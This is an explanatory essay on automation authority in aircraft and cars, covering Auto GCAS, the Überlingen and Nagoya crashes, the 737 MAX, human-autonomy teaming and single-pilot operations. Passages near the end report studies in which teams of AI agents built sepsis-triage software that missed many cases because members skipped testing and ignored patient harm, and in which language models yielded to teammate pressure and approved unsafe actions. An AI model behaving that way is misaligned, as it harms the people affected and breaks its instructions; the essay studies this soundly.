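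In this model, A means that the driver is about to change lanes, and BO means that the driver breaks off the attempt. Hard protection prevents the accident with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U). For soft protection, the probability is that product times P(BO|soft protection), and for a warning, it is the product times P(BO|warning). Hard protection is therefore again at least as good as the other two at preventing the accident. All three are equally likely to interfere with a safe lane change, but hard protection prevents the change, soft protection makes it take more effort, and a warning only annoys the driver.

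The choice between hard and soft protection therefore depends on who is more likely to be wrong when the human and the machine disagree. Soft protection lets a mistaken driver push through it, while hard protection blocks a driver who can see something the computer has misread. The computer is also more likely to be wrong about lane changes than about braking, because it can easily tell whether a driver is pressing the brake but has to guess whether the driver intends to change lanes.

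In driving-simulator studies published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings, automatic braking and hard protection. Warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers of real cars might be less accepting.

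Some airliners have had hard protection since at least 1991. Billings describes computerised controls that kept pilots from flying outside set limits. Hard protection suits a limit that a pilot seldom has a good reason to cross, provided that the computer has correct data on where the aircraft is relative to that limit.

Japanese authorities feared that automatic emergency braking would lead drivers to stop watching the road, so manufacturers presented it as a way to reduce the damage from collisions rather than prevent them, according to Inagaki's 2011 paper. Inagaki thinks this fear is probably misplaced. Emergency braking acts for only a few seconds and leaves no time to correct it, so drivers who relied on it would be risking their lives for almost no benefit. Automatic speed control is different because it lets drivers relax or attend to something else for long periods.

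Warnings can also make people less attentive, even when they keep final authority. In an experiment with 20 students that Inagaki describes in the 2005 paper, a simulated car with automatic speed control alerted the driver whenever the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to appear, and the students responded significantly late.

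### Fighters that pull up automatically

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is probably the clearest success for machine-initiated control. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and pulls up if a crash is imminent. According to Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), it needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, which makes it a soft protection.

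The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published count, up from 10 pilots and nine aircraft in 2020. The latest count comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

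The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system with Lockheed Martin. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The saves, by contrast, come from actual flights. Lockheed Martin has an interest in the count, but an aircraft recovering by itself while its pilot is unconscious is strong evidence that the system works.

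The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about one in 560. These figures do not measure how often the system pulls up needlessly in ordinary service, which a full comparison of harms would need to include.

The braking formula helps explain why this case is so favourable. An unconscious pilot will not respond to a warning, and a disoriented or overloaded one may not respond in time. A crash usually destroys the aircraft and kills the pilot, whereas a needless pull-up may only spoil a manoeuvre. The terrain also stays where the map shows it. AFRL describes the recovery as starting at the last instant, by which time a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. An airliner cannot manoeuvre as sharply as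 a fighter, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when it is harder to tell whether the crew is about to correct the path.

### Disobeying a collision advisory over Überlingen

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which advises the pilots but does not take control. When another aircraft comes too close, it tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, it coordinates the advice so that the aircraft move in opposite directions. The advice comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

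On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with this system converged over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Inagaki cites the collision as evidence that even professionals may not respond appropriately to a warning. It is weaker evidence that the machine should have flown the aircraft, because the second crew had contradictory instructions from a human and a machine, and a rule about which one to follow might have been enough to prevent the collision. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

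The collision also shows a problem with giving each captain final authority. The advisories work only if both crews follow them, so a captain who overrules one can endanger another aircraft even if that aircraft's crew does everything right. Automatic control would remove this problem, but as Inagaki notes, TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary advisories, and pilots could no longer disregard them.

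### Fighting the autopilot at Nagoya

In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the automation to climb away instead of landing. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew about the setting but did not use the correct procedure to cancel it, and kept trying to land. The automation treated the pilot's pressure on the controls as a disturbance and countered it. When the pilot pushed harder, the automation countered more strongly. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people.

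The pilot at Nagoya was entitled to cancel the automatic climb, so giving humans final authority in principle would not have changed anything. That authority was hard to use. Someone struggling with the controls will naturally push harder, and in a car with soft protection this is how the driver prevails. At Nagoya it made the conflict worse, because the pilot needed to follow a separate procedure to cancel the climb.

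The pilot and the automation were also sharing control when they should have been trading it. Each had a reasonable way to fly the aircraft, but combining the two was far more dangerous than either alone. Billings's requirement that each side know the other's intent was not met, because although the pilot knew what the automation was set to do, the automation could not detect that the pilot had decided to land.

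### Faulty data on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. The system acted without the pilots' approval and relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

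Inagaki and Sheridan's model includes this kind of error as P("U"|S), the probability that the computer mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one. But the model treats each occasion separately, whereas a broken sensor can give the same wrong reading for the rest of a flight. A low average rate of false interventions therefore isn't enough to make a system safe. Designers also need to know what happens if the same false intervention keeps recurring.

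The pilots could, in principle, override MCAS. They could counter it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they stopped. They could also cut the electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut the power, but then could not move the tail surface by hand and later switched the power back on. The authority to override an automated system is worth much less to pilots who don't understand the system, or who may lose control of the aircraft before they can stop the system for good.

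These two crashes are the best case for Billings's requirements, even if one rejects the axiom behind them. The Lion Air crew could not monitor a system they had never heard of, and neither crew could easily predict what it would do with false data. But the crashes are not a good argument against all machine-initiated control, because Auto GCAS also acts without the pilot's approval and has saved pilots who could not have acted for themselves.

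Boeing kept MCAS but changed its design. The system now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors show that the nose is too high, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

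## The automated system as a crew member

Researchers at NASA have proposed that crews and their automation should talk decisions over, much as two pilots would when choosing where to land with a sick passenger. Most decisions on a flight leave more time for this than an Auto GCAS recovery, which pulls a fighter out of a dive too quickly for any discussion with the pilot.

### Extending crew training to automation

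Shively and colleagues argued in 2018 that automation now poses much the same problem that crew resource management (CRM) addressed among pilots, because it holds data that the pilots lack, the pilots know things that it can't sense, and neither makes full use of the other. They want airlines to include automated partners in CRM training, and designers to build automation that suits the skills taught there. Researchers call this field human-autonomy teaming.

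One of those skills is to "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot says what they are about to do, the other pilot checks that it makes sense, and both watch the result. Pilots already do this when they change an autopilot setting, but the autopilot takes no part in the check.

The proposal relies heavily on the analogy with human crews. Nobody has established that crew resource management reduces accidents even among humans, so its success with them is limited evidence that it would work with machines.

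Automation could take part in such checks only if information flowed both ways. Pilots would need to give it facts missing from its databases, ask why it ranked an airport first, and have it assess an airport they prefer. It would need to show them its level of confidence and the other options it evaluated. In 2018, automation typically could not evaluate a pilot's option, give reasons for its own, or compare the two. Language models can now do all of this in conversation, although the reasons they give may not reflect how they reached the answer.

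The other requirement is a working agreement on who decides what, similar to the standard procedures that let pilots who have never met fly together. For example, software might have authority to follow a route until it detects a hazard, at which point it must prompt a person to decide whether to continue.

### A working agreement for a diversion

In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues work through a fuel leak on an airliner with one pilot on board. In their example, a person starts every step after the automation's first alert. The automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The pilot asks it to diagnose the problem and then to manage the fuel. The dispatcher has ground software plan a diversion and sends the plan to the pilot to inspect. Once the pilot agrees, the onboard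 automation clears the new route with air traffic control, and the pilot tells it to carry out the plan.

An agreement for the passenger with chest pain could follow the same pattern. The one below is an illustration, and its thresholds are invented:

| Term | Agreement between the crew and the ranking software |
|---|---|
| Starts when | A pilot selects "medical diversion" |
| The software does without asking | Collects weather, runway and fuel data; ranks the airports within range; updates the ranking |
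| The pilots supply | The doctor's advice, how urgent the case is, and what they know about nearby hospitals |
| The captain decides | Whether to divert and where, after consulting the dispatcher if time allows |
| Limits | The software may not change the route or contact air traffic control without the captain's approval, and no answer means no |
| The software must alert the crew when | The chosen airport closes; fuel on arrival would fall below the legal reserve; another airport becomes at least ten minutes quicker; or it has no data on something that could change the ranking, such as other diverted traffic |
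| The software stays silent when | The ranking changes by less than this |
| If nobody responds to a fuel or closure alert | It repeats the alert in another form after 30 seconds, then notifies the dispatcher |
| Ends when | The captain cancels it or the aircraft begins its approach |

The ten-minute threshold keeps the software from reporting every shift in the wind, which would soon become a nuisance. Shively and colleagues recommend such thresholds for the same reason and suggest that an agreement could also let automation make small course changes on its own.

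The alert about missing data works only if someone realises in advance that diverted traffic matters and writes it into the agreement, and no agreement would have covered what happened on Flight 232.

### Which crew skills a machine can supply

A captain's briefing covers the plan, the likely threats and how the crew will work together. Software can load the flight plan easily, but the captain's preferred alternative airport at each stage and what seems worrying about the weather are harder to enter. Shively and colleagues suggest an interface for entering such information, where the crew could also set working agreements. The software could store each pilot's preferences and apply them on the next flight. A new first officer also uses the briefing to judge whether the captain welcomes questions, which a machine does not need to do.

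Backup means taking on some of a colleague's work when they have too much. A machine has plenty of capacity to help, but it must first detect the overload, and an alert that it has taken over a task could distract a busy pilot. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the pilot choose when to get help, using a button, a dial or a spoken command. But Rouse's point about aids implies that an overloaded pilot may have no attention to spare for making that request.

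A machine is well suited to checking the pilots' work. It can compare every entry with the plan and detect when a task is running late, and it doesn't get bored. Pilots have a harder time checking the machine, because a monitoring system that has failed may look the same as one that has found nothing wrong. Shively and colleagues therefore want the automation to show that it is still working and to explain the logic behind its suggestions.

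Leadership is the crew skill that applies least to an automated system, because the human stays in command and would need thorough training in what the system can and can't do. The system's role is closer to that of a good follower.

Some evidence suggests that leading machines takes the same skills as leading people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had people lead teams of AI agents and teams of humans. Each leader worked with six randomly assigned human teams on a task in which different members held essential facts, according to NBER's *Leadership Skills*. Leaders' performance with the AI agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on human teams. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. A captain who is good at getting information from a first officer may therefore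 be good at getting it from software, though results from a laboratory puzzle may not carry over to a cockpit.

In the reduced-crew paper, Shively and colleagues also consider a machine that overrules its leader. In their scenario, a lone pilot approaching Washington disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The automation warns that it will lock the pilot out, does so if the pilot doesn't turn back, and alerts the dispatcher, who can restore the pilot's control. This is a design exercise that nobody has flown. Such a system would need extremely reliable detection, since automation acting on false data close to the ground contributed to the 737 MAX crashes.

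### Getting the human to listen

Shively and colleagues assume that automation, unlike many first officers, "will not fear speaking up", and ask how to make sure the human listens. When a captain ignores a message, a first officer can touch the captain's shoulder, change their tone of voice or use a standard phrase that signals alarm. Automation could also use several channels, but Shively and colleagues leave open which would work.

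More alerts do not necessarily help a crew, as Qantas Flight 32 showed. An engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore in November 2010 and damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to warnings. The alerting system often prompted them to repeat actions they had already completed, even as a fuel leak unbalanced the aircraft. It could not determine which warnings mattered. The crew did better once they set its instructions aside and worked out what still functioned, and they landed safely.

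A crew therefore has to take good alerts seriously and discount bad ones. Holding people accountable for the result seems to help. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output and miss what the machine has not flagged. The bias was less common when researchers held participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

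An automated system that raises objections might also make it easier for people to disagree with each other. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people who play devil's advocate risk being disliked or isolated, and that a language model in this role has improved group decisions under some conditions.

How the AI dissents also matters, however. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two versions of an AI dissenter in groups of seniors and juniors. Juniors were generally more positive about the process when the AI offered general counterarguments. When it relayed their own objections anonymously, they felt excluded and thought they had little influence. Seniors were satisfied with both versions. These ratings measure participants' experience, so they don't show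 which version led to better decisions. Anonymity would be useless in a two-pilot cockpit, because the captain would know who had objected.

The assumption that machines don't withhold warnings is sound for an alarm but less so for a language model. In one scenario tested by Wu and colleagues, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor fault as the main deadline approaches, a problem familiar from CRM. Five leading models got the team back on track in 67% to 94% of tests. But when a teammate in a negotiation pressed for its own terms and threatened to leave, the models accepted its weaker offer in 81% of runs, although they had been told to seek the best combined result. They were much firmer about safety, but approved unsafe actions more often when several teammates pressured them together. An airline would have to test whether a model keeps objecting under pressure, much as it would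 assess a new first officer.

### NASA's ground-station experiments

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises six NASA simulations of airliners with one pilot on board and support from the ground. Later European research has also examined reduced crews.

In the first experiment, ten two-pilot crews handled diversions both side by side and from separate stations. When apart, the pilots were less sure who was flying or whether the other had entered a new altitude, because they couldn't see each other's actions. The second experiment, with 18 crews, added a video link, shared charts and indicators of who was responsible for what. Crews with the indicators talked more and shared more information relevant to the decision. An automated partner also has no hands for a pilot to watch, so similar indicators would probably help there too.

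The third experiment, with 35 pilots, compared two kinds of support for an aircraft in trouble. Some participants had already been following the flight from the ground, while others joined with only a brief message. Battiste and colleagues found no difference in performance, which suggests that good displays can bring a newcomer up to date quickly.

In the fourth experiment, five dispatchers and five pilots supervised many aircraft using software that issued alerts and recommended diversion airports. They liked the software, but one participant was not always sure whether it was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. The speech system also spoke while people were talking.

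The researchers then built something close to working agreements. An operator could call one of 13 "plays", each for a particular kind of problem. A play set the weights for ranking airports and brought up a checklist, with the human's tasks in white and the software's in blue. The operator could adjust the weights with sliders and see how the ranking changed, but only the operator could carry out a recommendation. Four dispatchers and two pilots each managed about 30 aircraft with and without these tools. They preferred working with the tools and had a lower workload when they did.

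In the last study, 12 airline pilots used the tools in a cockpit simulator. Each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the tools and three without. Their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ with or without the tools, but they significantly preferred having them. The abstract nonetheless says pilots reported lower workload. Twelve pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Battiste and colleagues also don't report whether pilots chose better airports with the tools, the result that would matter most to an airline.

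Another experiment more directly compared treating a machine as a teammate with supervising it. Twenty-four people worked with a partner to defend a base using simulated uncrewed vehicles. Each participant tried both an operator-driven structure, in which they supervised the partner, and a role-driven structure, in which the two worked as a team with separate roles. The role-driven structure gave better performance on every measure and a lower workload.

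Some participants had a human partner and others had software. Team performance did not differ between these groups, but people communicated more with human partners and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable. The result supports dividing work in advance, as a working agreement does. It is weaker evidence on whether software can replace a human partner, because a sample this small could easily miss a difference.

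### How people behave with an AI teammate

People may behave differently just because they think a teammate is a machine. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), crews of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the view. In 12 crews, two participants worked with "Alice", an expert human whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. The other ten crews had no supposed AI member.

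The crews with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings than the all-human crews, even though one member was an expert. The difference was significant on intermediate and hard trials but not on easy ones. The participants who worked with Alice also talked less and made more control inputs than those in the all-human crews, as if compensating for a partner they didn't trust. Their opinion of Alice improved over the three sessions, but their crews still performed worse.

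This is consistent with people coordinating badly with anything they believe is a machine, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that belief. The researchers ran the all-human crews first and recruited new people for the second phase. They also trained Alice to behave consistently, which may have made her a less responsive partner than an ordinary participant. A cleaner test would use the same expert in both conditions and change only what the crew is told.

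An AI teammate can also raise output while changing how people work. Ju (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with a human or an AI partner on advertisements. Pairs with an AI produced 50% more per worker. They delegated more and kept more closely to the task, but their advertisements were more alike. Similar advertisements do little harm, but a crew that relies on second opinions would benefit less from them if its members' views converged.

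The evidence on AI leaders is very thin. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) is unusual in studying an agent that leads by allocating tasks to two people. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), Hughes and Habli reviewed 54 experiments. The AI managed others in only two and advised people in 32. Most of the experiments paired one human with one AI, often in a game, so they provide little evidence about how an automated member affects a crew of several people. Hughes and Habli also found that researchers use "human-AI team" for at least five different arrangements, and they question whether findings from one apply to another.

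### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

A crew may soon include several automated partners that also have to work with each other. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of AI agents could do better work than a single agent but behave less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens and how to correct it.

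In one task, Anthropic's Claude models built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to trade one against the other. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

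Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The shortfall was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. How an agent behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

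Much of the problem on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a job to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. However, the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome. It was instructed not to let the outcomes influence its labels, but if they did, the link between the behaviours and the outcomes would look stronger than it is. The link was weaker on the news task.

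Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, although on the news task it only partly closed the gap for one model. Shared responsibility failed similarly for the two pilots who reached Africa without enough fuel because each thought the other had arranged it.

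Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams of Claude models, with no human members. Still, a crew with several automated partners could reasonably borrow the idea by naming one member in its working agreement to check the combined result, with the authority to correct it.

### Whether a machine can belong to a crew

*Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) objects to treating automation as a teammate. It compares what makes human teams effective with what automation in a nuclear control room could do, and finds that the principles of human teamwork transfer badly to machines. Designers can give a machine authority to act, but people keep the responsibility. Unlike a pilot, who may die in a crash after misjudging the fuel, a machine has nothing at stake. It has no concern for the consequences of its actions, and appeals to team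 spirit don't affect it.

Some of their other objections are out of date because they apply to automation that exchanges information only in fixed formats and can't adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee. Language models don't have these limits, but better language and reasoning don't give them a stake in the outcome.

Joe and colleagues themselves say that this is "not a showstopper". They want designers to find another way to get the same benefit when a machine can't do what a human teammate does. For example, if a machine has no fear of a crash to keep it careful, designers can test it more thoroughly and have a person check its work. This is a good reply because the NASA proposal requires the machine to exchange information and keep to an agreement, not to care about the flight. The proposal also leaves the pilot in command and responsible for the team's performance.

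The word "teammate" could still mislead people about who is doing what. Joe and colleagues describe a nuclear plant that introduced computerised emergency procedures, which reduced the work so much that one supervisor could follow them alone. The other operators lost track of what was happening and were unsure what to do, which neither the designers nor the plant's staff had expected. Similarly, pilots who assume that software is managing the fuel may stop checking it themselves. A working agreement can guard against this by naming a person responsible for each task the machine performs.

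## What a second human in the crew contributes

If a pilot stops watching the fuel because software seems to be managing it, the other pilot may still notice a leak. This is cross-checking, in which one crew member compares another's actions or decisions with their own view of the situation and speaks up if the two differ. It can catch a wrong switch, a forgotten step or a bad decision.

A second pilot also adds spare capacity, for example by talking to controllers while the first pilot flies. If one pilot becomes unable to do the job, whether from illness, exhaustion or anything else, the other can take over. A crew can have some of these benefits without the rest. A pilot asleep in a bunk can eventually take over but can't check a colleague's work in the meantime. An autopilot adds a lot of capacity, but it will fly to the wrong airport if a pilot enters that destination.

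### Proposals for one pilot at the controls

Proposals to fly airliners with a single pilot at the controls depend on how far automation can replace each of these contributions. In extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner would carry two pilots, but one could sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone. The aim is to reduce the number of extra pilots that very long flights now carry so that everyone can rest. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board from takeoff to landing.

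Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the new proposal, the other pilot could be alone for two and a half hours.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, commissioned a study led by Dutch and German aerospace research centres after manufacturers raised the idea. The researchers consulted Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as associations of pilots, airlines and controllers (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). The final reports appeared in June 2025. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew flights are as safe as flights with two working pilots.

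### How much one pilot can handle

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports two experiments. In the larger one, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, for 18 runs in total. The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone.

In one scenario, off the coast of Portugal, the cabin crew reported over 35 minutes that a passenger was unwell, then unconscious, then stable, and finally having a heart attack. Most of the lone pilots found this manageable, with a median rating of 3 out of 10 for mental demand. In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed, and three of the nine pilots rated the mental demand between 8 and 10. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm.

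Several pilots said the A350's automation made the hydraulic failure manageable, and that the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus or without an autopilot. Automation can therefore supply most of the spare capacity a lone pilot needs in the cruise, as long as it keeps working when other systems fail.

### Checking the choice of airport

Cross-checking was harder to replace. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and in four of those the crew later changed it. A change does not prove that the first choice was wrong, but one first officer had set course for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He realised this while explaining his decision to the captain, and they diverted to Faro instead.

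The captain did not need to know more than the first officer for this to work. In another crew, the captain initially chose Lisbon after missing a published notice. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that lone pilots explain problems aloud, if necessary to a rubber duck on top of the instrument panel. That may help pilots spot gaps in their own reasoning, but it won't give them information they have missed, such as the weather in Lisbon.

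Two pilots can also miss the same thing. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked. By that calculation, only London, an hour further away, had a long enough runway, but the aircraft's instruction was to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether these crews left out reverse thrust to gain an extra margin or by mistake.

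Zon and Roelen expect software to be able to check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Software could probably catch the closure of Lisbon, and pilots in the experiment asked for a system that would suggest airports as a second opinion. Such a system still could not warn about factors its designers had left out, just as the diversion software that recommended Hanover could not warn about traffic. It would also need information that did not come from the pilots. The built-in cockpit system that calculated landing distances in the simulator relied on the pilots to enter the hydraulic failure, so it could not have detected that they had entered the wrong one.

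The remaining option is for pilots to check their own work. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* that the pilot may then be the common cause of an error and the failure to catch it.

These results don't show how many errors a second pilot prevents, because the experiment did not include ordinary crews with both pilots on duty throughout, and some such crews might also have headed for Lisbon.

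### Noticing that a pilot has collapsed

A second pilot's value is clearest when the first becomes incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from the 1980s in which 51 airline pilots became incapacitated and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. In charter and similar operations, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a lone pilot who fainted briefly and recovered might never have appeared in accident data.

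Medical standards for pilots depend on this protection. Under a widely used rule, an airline pilot may have up to a 1% chance per year of becoming incapacitated, which is about one in a million per hour. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* explains that the rule relies on the second pilot to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. A pilot flying alone would not have that reduction. Current European rules would not let pilots aged 60 to 64 fly alone, or pilots whose medical certificates require a qualified co-pilot.

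It is much less clear how often pilots become incapacitated. The study surveyed European pilots and received 6,300 usable responses. On average, respondents recalled taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once every 10,000 flight hours. That is more than 2,000 times the rate of medical incapacitation that an earlier study found among US airline pilots. Memory is a poor guide to rates, and a few extreme answers can inflate an average; one respondent's answers implied 13 such takeovers a year. The survey is more useful for identifying causes. Fatigue was the most common, mentioned in 39% of the answers that specified a cause, followed by stomach illness at 28%.

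A replacement for the second pilot must first notice that the remaining pilot is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Boeing has a system that alerts the crew if nobody has touched certain controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them for long stretches of the cruise. Regular visits from cabin crew could help, although a visit every 15 minutes might come too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

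Automation performs better once it has detected that the pilot cannot act. Some Airbus aircraft can already make an emergency descent or follow a collision-avoidance instruction automatically. These functions could protect the aircraft while the resting pilot woke up and reached the controls. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be more dangerous, because at 35,000 feet people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up and put on an oxygen mask within that time.

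### Waking a colleague in an emergency

Calling back a resting pilot in an emergency adds to the lone pilot's work, because the lone pilot has to deal with the emergency while briefing a colleague who may still be groggy on what has happened. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested the effect with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. This time the captain flew and the first officer slept. For three crews, the researchers interrupted the first officer's rest after 67 minutes by closing the destination airport, then started an engine fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer finished resting as planned, and the same fire started about 40 minutes later.

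The interrupted crews carried out the urgent steps about as fast as the others. They took longer to clear the fire warning completely, averaging 6.1 minutes against 2.3, but one slow crew accounted for much of the difference. The researchers did not consider that step urgent. One first officer felt unfit to help after waking, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. The interrupted crews also said it was hard to start working together again. One captain deliberately slowed down to give his first officer more time to wake up.

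Staying awake may be as big a problem as waking up. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. But they had arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep and were not allowed coffee. The researchers planned for ten crews but recruited only five, and again there was no comparison with an ordinary two-pilot crew. The experiment is good evidence only that the problem deserves study.

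### A captain who will not stay passive

To allow for sleep inertia, the procedure in the A350 experiment barred a returning captain from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This created a conflict over command, because the captain still had command authority and legal responsibility for the flight but could not use that authority during those minutes. The procedure did not clearly give it to the first officer.

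The crews resolved this in different ways. Captains broke the rule in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, for instance by calculating landing performance or joining the discussion of where to land. Some first officers made the decision alone. Another kept flying towards Iceland after the hydraulic failure so that the captain could take part, which left fewer good options among the British airports behind them. One pilot objected that "the diversion decision is not a SFO [senior first officer] decision", but also found 15 minutes a long time to wait.

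These captains had spent the time in a briefing room or coffee bar, not asleep, so the rule must have seemed especially pointless to them. A captain who had just woken up might wait more willingly, or might feel alert while still thinking badly. Zon and Roelen warn that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly, which is a reason to keep some fixed limit even though pilots dislike it.

The authority gradient also affects a first officer's decision to wake the captain. In the medical scenario, four of the nine lone pilots called early and tended to have less work later, while the other five waited until the heart attack. Almost all the pilots mentioned the embarrassment of waking a colleague without good reason, and first officers said it would be worse if the colleague was the captain.

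A working agreement could remove some of this uncertainty. Niedermeier and Buch recommend clear conditions for ending a pilot's rest, and suggest that the crew choose diversion airports beforehand so that the first officer can start towards one alone. The crew would then review the decision once the captain was fit. This seems better than leaving the captain nominally in command but silent, though the crew would still have to handle emergencies they had not discussed.

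If the lone pilot collapses, nobody can brief the pilot returning from rest. Cabin crew who come to help may not realise that the pilot now in charge has just woken up. The EASA study warns of a "leadership vacuum" in which nobody is sure who should do what.

### What "not demonstrated" means

Under the standard the study applied, those who want to change the rules had to show that safety would be at least as good, and they had not. The study does not show that extended minimum-crew operations are unsafe.

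The researchers reached this conclusion partly because they lacked information. Manufacturers told them that new aircraft would monitor the pilot and help the crew with handovers, but did not provide details of these systems, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. Better information could change that part of the conclusion. The doubts about detecting incapacitation are better supported because they also rest on a review of existing technology. EASA is not bound by the researchers' conclusion.

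The manufacturers' case is reasonable, because the cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, both pilots would be on duty for takeoff and landing, and automation already does most of the routine flying. Airbus also intends to improve on present cockpits. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list its design aims, which include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and making errors less likely. Two pilots on duty are not always both alert, so planned rest in a bunk could well be safer than accidental sleep at the controls. Three in four European pilots in a union survey reported brief involuntary sleep in the cockpit, according to airliners.de's *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*.

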